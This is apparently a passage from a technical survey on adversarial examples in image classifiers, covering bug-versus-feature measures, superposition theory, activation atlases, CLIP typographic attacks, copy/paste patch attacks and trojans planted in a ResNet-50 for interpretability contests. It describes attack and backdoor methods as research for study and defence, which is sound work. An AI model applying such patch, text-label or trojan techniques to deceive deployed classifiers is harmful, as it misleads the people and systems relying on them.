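Suppose the four networks assign a photograph probabilities of 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and the average distance between cats and dogs is 0.6. If a perturbation changes the probabilities to 20% and 80%, the distance is 0.52 and the score is 0.87, so the perturbation has changed features that all the networks use. If the probabilities change only to 88% and 12%, the distance is 0.023 and the score is 0.04, which indicates a bug.

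To check the measure, Crawford and colleagues altered adversarial examples with the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95% of the time, while examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 4% of the time and usually reverted to the correct label.

They then attacked three ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack and, after the slash, the percentage of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.10. A dash marks a combination without a figure.

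| L∞ budget (out of 255) | Ordinary training | Robustified dataset | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5 / 64.3 | – | – |
| 3 | 3.7 / 39.6 | 42.2 / 40.3 | 83.2 / – |
| 5 | 0.7 / 14.5 | 9.3 / 30.9 | 78.8 / 42.8 |
| 8 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 2.0 / 9.6 | 61.6 / 36.6 |
| 16 | 0.7 / – | 1.7 / – | 14.2 / 24.5 |
| 32 | – | – | 1.4 / 3.5 |

With the ordinary network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget exploited bugs, but almost none did at 8/255. The adversarially trained network showed the same shift, but only at much larger budgets. Exploiting a bug apparently takes smaller changes to an image than altering its features does.

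Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran found them for almost every image by searching for them. PGD keeps raising the probability of the target class after the label has changed, and with a larger budget it ends up adding features of that class. The percentages therefore describe what PGD finds, and another attack could give a different mixture.

The measure could also misclassify some quirks as features. All five networks have the same design and training, so a weakness that this training always produces would count as a feature of the data. Results from Li and her co-authors suggest that such weaknesses exist.

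A further experiment used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it reduced the share of low-scoring examples from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average L2 change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially trained network. The method seems to remove bugs without making the features more robust.

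### Why the robustified dataset falls short

At 8/255, the network trained on the robustified dataset kept only 2.0% accuracy, while the adversarially trained one kept 61.6%. This test is harsher than the original study's, because on CIFAR-10 an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with an L2 norm of up to 1.74, more than three times the largest budget in that study. At 3/255, the network trained on the robustified dataset still kept 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for ordinary training, so the original finding holds for small perturbations. Li and colleagues likewise measured 18.9% under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported.

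Crawford and colleagues found that non-robust features had returned. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful adversarial examples scored below 0.10, so most of them changed features that the other networks also used. This contradicts one possible explanation for the gap, that the robustified dataset removes non-robust features but gives no protection against bugs.

The researchers then repeated the robustifying procedure, using the network trained on the robustified dataset in place of the adversarially trained one. If that network had learned robust features, the new images should have looked like the classes on their labels. But they mostly looked like the random images the procedure had started from, as in the control dataset. The researchers judged this by eye, but this judgement fits the attack results.

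Their explanation is that robust features can be built from many non-robust ones. An image edited to contain a robust feature then also contains its non-robust components, and a model trained in the ordinary way can learn to use those instead.

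## Overlapping features as a cause of adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial examples to fragile patterns in photographs. Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores features so that they overlap. Superposition may also be why many of InceptionV1's units are polysemantic. If features have to share units, an attacker may be able to disturb one feature by slightly changing many others.

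*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explored this idea with toy models, which are very small networks trained on invented data. Because the researchers chose the features, they could see exactly how a network stored each one.

### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. If feature i has the direction vᵢ and is present with strength aᵢ, the layer's activations h are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. The next layer can read off feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ. If every direction has a length of 1, the result is

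```
vⱼ · h  =  aⱼ  +  sum over all other features i of  aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)
```

The sum at the end is called interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but a layer with n dimensions has room for only n such directions. In the two-unit layer that illustrated sparse autoencoders, cats had the direction (1, 0) and cars had (0.6, 0.8). If there is no cat, a car with a strength of 5 therefore still gives a "cat" readout of 3.

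Superposition makes some interference unavoidable, but it can still be worthwhile if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. In one toy model, a network had only two dimensions in which to store five features of decreasing importance. When all five were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

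A network can also remove weak interference by subtracting a small amount before the ReLU. Suppose it subtracts 0.2 from a feature's readout, and 50 other features each overlap with this one by 0.1. If just one of them is active, with a strength of 0.1, it adds 0.01 to the readout, which the subtraction removes. But if an attacker activates all 50 at that strength, they add 0.5, and 0.3 remains after the subtraction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes the same effect in pixels, where many tiny changes add up to a large one.

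### Six classes in two dimensions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) worked out which attack best exploits interference in a simple classifier. In the simplest version, the classifier's input has one number per class, which represents the evidence for that class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. One linear layer compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and another turns the result into logits. After training, both layers use nearly the same direction wᵢ for class i.

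Raising the evidence for class i by 1 moves the compressed activations by wᵢ. This changes the gap between the logits of classes k and j by

```
wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)
```

For a given L2 budget, the attack that most favours class k over class j changes each class's evidence in proportion to this number.

Suppose there are six classes in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 placed 60 degrees apart. Then w₁ is (1, 0), w₂ is (0.5, 0.87), and the difference w₂ − w₁ is (−0.5, 0.87), which equals w₃. To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker therefore changes the six inputs in the proportions −0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The table shows this attack at a fifth of that size.

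| Class | Evidence before | Change | Evidence after | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The network now outputs class 2, although the evidence for class 1 is still more than twice that for any other class. The evidence changes most for classes 3 and 6, which are neither the original class nor the target. These changes account for two thirds of the shift in the difference between the logits of classes 1 and 2, while changes in the evidence for classes 1 and 2 account for only a sixth.

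With six dimensions, each class could have a direction at right angles to all the others, and the logits would equal the evidence. An attacker could then make the network answer "2" only by giving class 2 more evidence than class 1, which would make "2" the correct answer.

The formula considers only two classes at a time. If an attacker used it to turn class 1 into class 3, the network would output class 2 along the way. Networks also don't always space their features so evenly. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues arrange six features in a hexagon when the features form three correlated pairs, but not when they are independent.

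### Changing superposition and robustness in toy models

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's norm. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

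*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) takes this idea further with toy models trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct all 100. Each feature has a vector whose length is close to 1 if the model stores the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared lengths is therefore roughly the number of stored features. A model that stores 60 has three features per dimension.

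One experiment varied superposition by training 30 models on data of different sparsity, from features that were always present to features present 10% of the time. Models with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable to a gradient attack. Vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. One reason could be that a feature's opposite can only lower its readout, and the ReLU turns negative readouts into zero.

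Making the data sparser also changes the inputs being attacked, so this comparison is not perfectly controlled. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make attacks harder, not easier, because sparse inputs leave fewer active ReLUs for an attacker to use.

They then varied robustness and measured superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In one pair of models, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Robust models were often harder to attack than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number. Elhage and colleagues had also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the perturbations were as large as 80% of the input's norm.

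### Reconstructing the activations of ResNet-18

For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they couldn't count them. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. They expected more superposition to make the activations harder to reconstruct. At all three settings, the more robust networks had lower reconstruction errors.

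The researchers had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they couldn't test whether reducing it makes the network more robust. At most, this experiment shows that adversarial training reduces superposition.

It is uncertain whether less superposition explains the lower autoencoder error in robust networks. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what else could have lowered the error, but two other explanations are plausible. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, so its activations may contain less detail. They may also vary along fewer directions. Suppose a robust layer's activations vary along 50 directions and an ordinary layer's along 500, all at right angles. An autoencoder with 32 active features would probably do better on the robust layer, although neither layer has any superposition. Gorton and Lewis standardised each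 network's activations, which removes differences in scale but not in detail or number of directions.

Adversarial examples made with PGD also activated more autoencoder features in the network's last stage, 351 on average compared with 126 for unaltered images. Interference between overlapping features would produce such an increase. But examples made with a single gradient step activated only 128, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs may need more features to describe unusual activations, whatever their cause.

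Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a less consistent effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, but calculated an effective number of features from how evenly the features share the total activation. For example, four features with equal shares count as 4, while four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.2.

Adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 cut this number by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. The increase disappeared in a version a quarter as wide. Smaller networks tended to gain features when trained to distinguish two classes and to lose them when trained on ten. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network can add features to become robust if it has spare capacity, but otherwise has to drop some.

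The two studies may be compatible, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave a ResNet-18 much less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. Both also depend on autoencoders, which can give different feature counts for the same network when their settings change. But if adversarial training can increase the number of features while making a network more robust, reducing superposition can't be the only way to make a network more robust.

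### Predicting attacks and transfer

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether PGD finds the attack that their formula predicts. They compared the two attacks by cosine similarity, which would be about 0 for unrelated directions. The similarity averaged 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

PGD's perturbations were almost certain to resemble the formula's predictions, because in a linear network the gradient that PGD follows is a weighted sum of those predictions for the different wrong classes. Square Attack is a more independent test because it uses the network's outputs but no gradients. With 90 classes, its perturbations had a similarity of 0.55 to the formula's predictions, which is weaker than PGD's but still far above chance.

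The results on transfer are more informative. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the dot products between directions are the same in both networks, and so is the best attack. Stevinson et al. therefore expected attacks to transfer between networks that arrange their classes similarly. They trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data and tested 45 pairs of networks for each kind. The similarity figures below compare the angles between classes in the two networks, for six classes in two dimensions.

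| Evidence in the training data | Similarity of arrangement | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each class | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours around a ring often active together | 0.92 | 98% |

Correlations in the data evidently constrain how a network arranges its features, and attacks transfer when the arrangements match. This may explain why networks with no training images in common can share adversarial examples, as long as their images have similar correlations.

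When every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack was 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions and 31.0% with six classes in two. The extra class probably explains little of that difference, but having fewer dimensions may explain some of it, because extra dimensions helped somewhat even when the ratio of classes to dimensions stayed the same.

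### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers for their main image tests. They inserted a narrow bottleneck layer just before the logits to force the classes to share dimensions. For each successful attack, they calculated how much the perturbation raised or lowered each logit, and compared this with the pattern predicted from the class directions. They left out the original and target classes, which would match in any case. In one example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", as predicted.

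They repeated the test on ResNet-50, which is convolutional. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and measured patterns on CIFAR-10.

| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The high correlations partly follow from the design, because a perturbation can affect the logits only through the numbers in the bottleneck. If there are only two, favouring "car" over "truck" largely determines the effect on the other eight classes.

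The ResNet-50 results suggest that the pattern isn't limited to transformers, but they provide little evidence about unmodified convolutional networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers before its logits, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't have to overlap there, whereas they must in ResNet-18, which has only 512. Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers without a bottleneck. The correlation was 0.14 with their usual weight decay and rose to 0.79 with 20 times as much, which made the activations vary along fewer directions. They didn't repeat this test on a convolutional network. Extending the method to inner layers, which contain units such as curve detectors, would first require identifying the features there.

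Another of their measurements fits the theory poorly. When they widened the transformer's bottleneck from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under a weak attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from this result that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve. But removing most of the overlap between classes also hardly protected the network from attack. The remaining weakness could come from superposition in earlier layers, which they didn't measure, or from something else.

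### Overlapping directions and fragile patterns

Superposition and non-robust features lead to many of the same predictions. Either can explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar photographs should arrange their features in similar ways, as the superposition theory requires, and learn similar patterns, as the non-robust features theory requires. On both theories, a robust network may have to give up useful features, which would make it less accurate, but its remaining features should be easier to interpret.

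In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) combined the two theories in a toy model with 100 features. Elimadi made 30 features six times stronger to represent robust features, and reduced the other 70 to a fifth of their strength to represent non-robust ones. With adversarial training, the model dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested, whereas with ordinary training it kept all 100 at two of the levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features.

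However, the design makes this outcome likely. The attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's norm, or roughly 1, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2, so an attack could easily outweigh it. Elimadi notes that the explanation still needs testing on real networks.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature's fragility depends on the data and on how much the attacker may change the input, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on the network, because the same feature can be robust if it has its own direction and fragile if it overlaps with others. Giving a network more dimensions without changing the data should therefore make it more robust if superposition is the cause, but not if the data are. The extra dimensions greatly improved robustness in the toy classifier but hardly at all in the transformer's last layer.

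The contents of the perturbations could also help to distinguish between the theories. In the six-class example, the attack from class 1 to class 2 raises the evidence for class 3 twice as much as the evidence for class 2. A network trained on such images labelled "2" would tend to learn the wrong association. But the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on their next-class set learned to recognise many unaltered images, so those perturbations must have contained many of the target's own features.

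This doesn't rule out superposition, because real networks have far more than two dimensions. When the class directions are nearly at right angles, the formula gives the largest changes to the original class and the target. The experiment with random targets fits superposition even more easily. Averaged over the five possible original classes, the changes that produce class 2 are in the proportions 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −0.5, so the evidence for class 2 rises most.

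Useful patterns in the data can't easily explain the adversarial examples that Nakkiran designed to fool only one network, but superposition may do better. If the arrangement of features depends partly on a network's random starting weights, each network will have some overlaps that others lack. Comparing Nakkiran's perturbations with the overlaps in the attacked network would test this explanation.

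Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. Their toy classifier supports this claim because the correct label depends only on the total evidence for each class, and attacks still succeed when the classes overlap. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change, which may be superposition in networks short of capacity and something else in others.

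## Predicting a classifier's mistakes from its visualised units

Most of the attacks described so far use gradients to change a photograph in ways that rarely mean anything to a person. Other researchers have looked at pictures of what a network has learned, predicted a mistake it would make, and tested the prediction on photographs. This is a harder test of a visualisation than whether it looks convincing, because the prediction can be wrong.

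### A map of a million activations

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of the combinations of units that InceptionV1 uses, since units rarely act alone. Making an activation atlas takes four steps:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network and record one layer's activations at a single random position in each.
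2. Arrange the million lists of activations on a flat map, so that similar lists are close together.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. Synthesise an image for each average.

The last step uses a slightly different objective from ordinary feature visualisation. Carter and his co-authors maximise the dot product between the image's activations and the cell's average, multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two. Suppose the average is (1, 1), so both units are equally active. An image with activations of (4, 4) has the right mixture, but its dot product is 8, while an image with activations of (10, 0) gets 10. Multiplying by the cosine similarity leaves the first score at 8 and lowers the second to 7.1.

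They then estimated how much the activations in each cell contribute to each class by multiplying every activation by the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that activation, and adding up the products. These estimates let them compare two similar classes, such as "grey whale" and "great white shark", by plotting each synthesised image according to which class it supports more.

One image on the shark side of that comparison seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. Its activations also contributed strongly to "baseball", so the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's top label became "great white shark" with a small baseball and "baseball" with a larger one.

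In a comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba side showed a round, shiny, metallic object that also supported "steam locomotive". The network apparently used the same units for locomotives and air tanks. A third comparison suggested that adding noodles would make the network classify a frying pan as a wok. This worked less well, and the noodle images were also nearer the middle of the plot, where contributions to the two classes differ less. Confusing the pans because of noodles may also be a different kind of mistake from the baseball one, since the training photographs probably contain more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles.

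Carter and colleagues tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches produced the predicted label in about two photographs out of five, or one in two if the researchers could choose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also pasted in patches of random noise, to check that the objects weren't changing the label just by covering part of the whale or the frying pan. But noise is a weak control because, unlike a baseball, it isn't a distinct object that the network recognises well. Pasting in other familiar objects would have been a better test of whether the stitching mattered.

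The researchers acknowledge that some class comparisons suggested no patches and that some synthesised images led to patches with little or no effect. They don't give numbers for these failures, and they tested only one network.

### Units that respond to a thing and its name

CLIP, which some of the studies above used to judge images, learned by matching pictures from the internet with their captions. One version processes the pictures with an enlarged ResNet-50, a convolutional network. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the units in that network's last convolutional layer using synthesised images, the photographs that activated each unit most, and pictures of English words.

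One unit responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man, to drawings of him, and to a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a unit in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. Goh and his co-authors call units like the Spider-Man one multimodal. In a sample of 50 units from the layer, they judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% neither.

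If a unit responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on something else might make the network classify that thing as the object. The researchers put wrong handwritten labels on several everyday items, and CLIP's classification often changed. To measure how often this works, they printed a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7–8% of the pixels. Without the words, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations labelled 74.2% of these photographs correctly.

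| Word added | Intended label | Success | How they found the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% | Looking at units |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% | Trying out class names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | Looking at units |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% | Looking at units |

"Meow" and the dollar signs are the best evidence that the units were informative, because neither is the name of a class. Someone who knew only that CLIP responds to text would probably have tried "cat" or "piggy bank". The piggy bank unit also responded to the words "price" and "cheap". "Trash" came from a unit that responded to both waste containers and necklaces, so even a polysemantic unit can lead to a good prediction.

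The general idea of attacking CLIP with text may not have required looking at units. According to the article's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. Radford proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. Several of the words used in the attacks, including "pizza" and "rifle", came from a search through all the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked.

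The success rates also cover only the words that Goh and colleagues chose to report. The researchers don't say how many other words they got from looking at the units, or how many of those failed. We therefore can't work out from the table how often looking at a unit produces a word that works.

Some of what CLIP has learned may not be visible in single units. In *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, OpenAI's team reports that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco unit and couldn't break the concept down neatly into units for things like "California" and "city". It would be difficult to predict mistakes about San Francisco by looking at units one by one.

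### Switching off the response to text

The 2021 experiments changed the photographs but not the network, so they couldn't show which parts of CLIP cause the wrong labels. Later researchers looked for these parts by intervening inside versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides a photograph into patches and uses components called attention heads to pass information between them. Some of this information goes to the class token, an extra entry that represents the whole image.

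In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found attention heads in the later layers that pass information about written words to the class token. Switching these heads off improved accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading text by up to 22.06% and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than 1%.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for such heads without using class labels. They trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns separate features for each head, then used two measures. The first is how similar the images that activate a feature are. Images that activate a feature for Siamese cats look alike, while those that activate a feature for a piece of text may share only the lettering. The second measure uses images with added text and compares how strongly patches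 with and without text support the feature. If the average support is 0.6 from patches with text and 0.2 from the others, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

Moving attention from the patches to the class token in the heads that stood out improved accuracy by up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP and four sets of attacked images, and lowered it by at most 1% on ordinary images. The typical gain is smaller. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar intervention also helps larger models that process images with CLIP and then answer questions about them.

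*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists earlier defences, including transforming CLIP's output, retraining it on artificial attacks, and adding a learned token before the class names. These could work without anyone knowing where CLIP processes text. The success of the newer methods is better evidence about the mechanism, because suppressing the wrong attention heads should not have repaired the labels. But those methods were applied to transformers, so they don't test the units that Goh and his co-authors examined in the convolutional version.

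### Starting from an attack that people can describe

Another way to find an understandable mistake is to generate an attack and look at what it contains. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used an image generator to make small patches that would cause a ResNet-50 to label photographs of bees as "fly" when pasted into them. They adjusted the generator's internal activations instead of the pixels, so the patches tended to contain things a person could describe. An ordinary adversarial patch for the same task had fine patterns and no coherent objects.

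The generated patches contained coloured circles, which reminded the researchers of traffic lights. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, and the network's classification changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

They call this a copy/paste attack, and it tests whether they understood the patch correctly. The generated patch might have fooled the network through a faint pattern that has nothing to do with the circles. An ordinary photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same pattern, so the photograph's success suggests that the visible circles matter. The test is imperfect because photographs also contain non-robust features, and choosing the most effective of several photographs may favour those whose non-robust features happen to help the attack.

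Visualising the classes would have been less helpful. When the researchers synthesised images for "fly", they saw little that resembled a traffic light. They had also found that pasting a blue object into a photograph of an Indian elephant could make the network classify the animal as an African elephant, but the synthesised African elephants were no bluer than the Indian ones. As with the hartebeest and the impala, a picture of one class may not show what separates it from a similar one. The patch, however, has to contain whatever shifts the network's classification of a bee photograph towards "fly". Activation atlases address the limits of single-class pictures by plotting the difference between two classes.

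However, the researchers selected their examples in two ways. They allowed themselves up to ten natural photographs to paste for nearly every attack, and they showed results for the six of 50 source photographs where the attack most increased confidence in the target class. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

### Counting the failures

Selection matters because some attempts will succeed for reasons unrelated to the researcher's hypothesis. Suppose one pasted object in ten changes the label to the intended class, whether or not the hypothesis is correct. A researcher who tries ten objects then has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A striking example shows that the mistake exists, but readers can learn little from it about the method that led to it unless they know how many attempts were made.

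Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search and counted the results. Their program, SNAFUE, generates adversarial patches and records the activations they produce near the end of a ResNet-18. It then searches 265,457 natural images for the 300 that produce the most similar activations, excluding any with the target class among the network's top ten labels. It pastes these 300 into photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that work best.

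SNAFUE found successful patches for all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of, including three from the activation atlas study. In most cases, the patches had features similar to those in the original attacks. The atlas study used InceptionV1, so some of these mistakes are probably common to networks trained on ImageNet.

The researchers then attacked all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using as targets the five classes the network most often confused with each. Only 6.9% of the 50,000 patches succeeded on at least half of the source photographs. When the researchers used pieces cut from photographs of the target class, with the same amount of screening, the figure was 10.4%. The program's patches succeeded about two thirds as often as pieces of the target class, even though the program was meant to exclude images that resembled that class.

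Attacks between unrelated classes nearly always failed by this standard. The researchers tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of vehicle, sign or traffic light, and only one patch in 1,000 worked on at least half of the photographs. They also list ways the program goes wrong. In one case, it made the network mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants by pasting in African elephants, which revealed nothing new. In another, the patches shared brown animals, eyes, noses and green grass, and it was unclear which of these mattered.

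These counts measure how often the search succeeds, not how often people predict correctly, because people described the patches only after the program had tested them. For example, the patches suggest that adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope makes the network answer "carton". To test that prediction, someone would have to paste new photographs of cats into photographs of envelopes.

### Mistakes planted on purpose

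Researchers need to know what a network's mistakes are to measure how often people identify them correctly. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted 12 mistakes, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50 by retraining it on data that included falsified examples. Four were triggered by a small picture pasted into the photograph, four by a texture applied to the whole photograph, and four by an ordinary object. A smiley face made the network classify photographs as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a fork made it classify them as "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

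For each planted mistake, participants saw pictures made by one of nine methods and chose the trigger from eight options. A tenth group saw pictures from all nine. Each group had 100 people, and random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method led to more than 50% correct answers, and none reliably revealed the triggers that were textures. There was no convincing evidence that pictures made with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* helped participants identify triggers.

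The researchers visualised the ten units in the second-to-last layer that did most to raise the logit of the wrong class. This worked less well than visualising the logit itself. They suggest that the network uses many units together to recognise a trigger, and that pictures of single units mostly show things unrelated to it.

The study may overstate or understate how well visualisations reveal real mistakes. Planted mistakes tend to be unusually strong associations, so real ones may be harder to find. But the participants had only a set of pictures and a multiple-choice question, whereas a researcher can form a hypothesis, test it and try again.

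*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on the same network. One entry beat the previous record of 49% correct answers. Contestants also had to identify four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The five entries got 15 of their 20 guesses right. The wrong ones included "barrel" for the carrot and "white dog" for the chair.

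Two entries identified all four, and both compared the altered network with a normal one. Researchers usually can't do this for a mistake learned from ordinary training data, because they have no copy of the network without the mistake. Another entry used synthesised images of the wrong class and found three of the four. Its developers noticed that maximising the logit tended to hide the trigger, because the normal features of a class such as "cicada" are still the strongest evidence for it. They maximised a cosine similarity instead, but the normal features still dominated many of the images.

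### Mistakes that pictures of units don't suggest

All the correct predictions in these studies involve changes that people can see and name, such as a baseball, a traffic light or a written word. None of the researchers predicted from looking at a unit that changing each pixel by one brightness level would make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Szegedy and his co-authors discovered such perturbations by optimisation. Cammarata and colleagues came closest to such a prediction when they suspected that changes to individual pixels could disturb the curve detectors, but adversarial examples had been well known for years by then.

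The methods partly explain this. An activation atlas contains only activations from ordinary photographs, averaged over each cell, so it can't show combinations that occur only in altered photographs. The constraints used to synthesise images mostly remove faint patterns, and even if one survived, a person would have trouble describing it well enough to predict its effect on a different photograph.

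Protection against one kind of mistake may not help with the other. A pasted baseball changes many pixels by far more than the budgets normally used in adversarial training allow, so a network's accuracy under those budgets doesn't show how it will handle the baseball. In a small experiment in their 2021 study, Casper and colleagues trained a network on their own generated attacks for five pairs of similar classes. Its accuracy at telling the two classes apart rose by an average of 42 percentage points. The improvement was large, but the experiment covered only the kinds of attack used in training, which the researchers first had to find.
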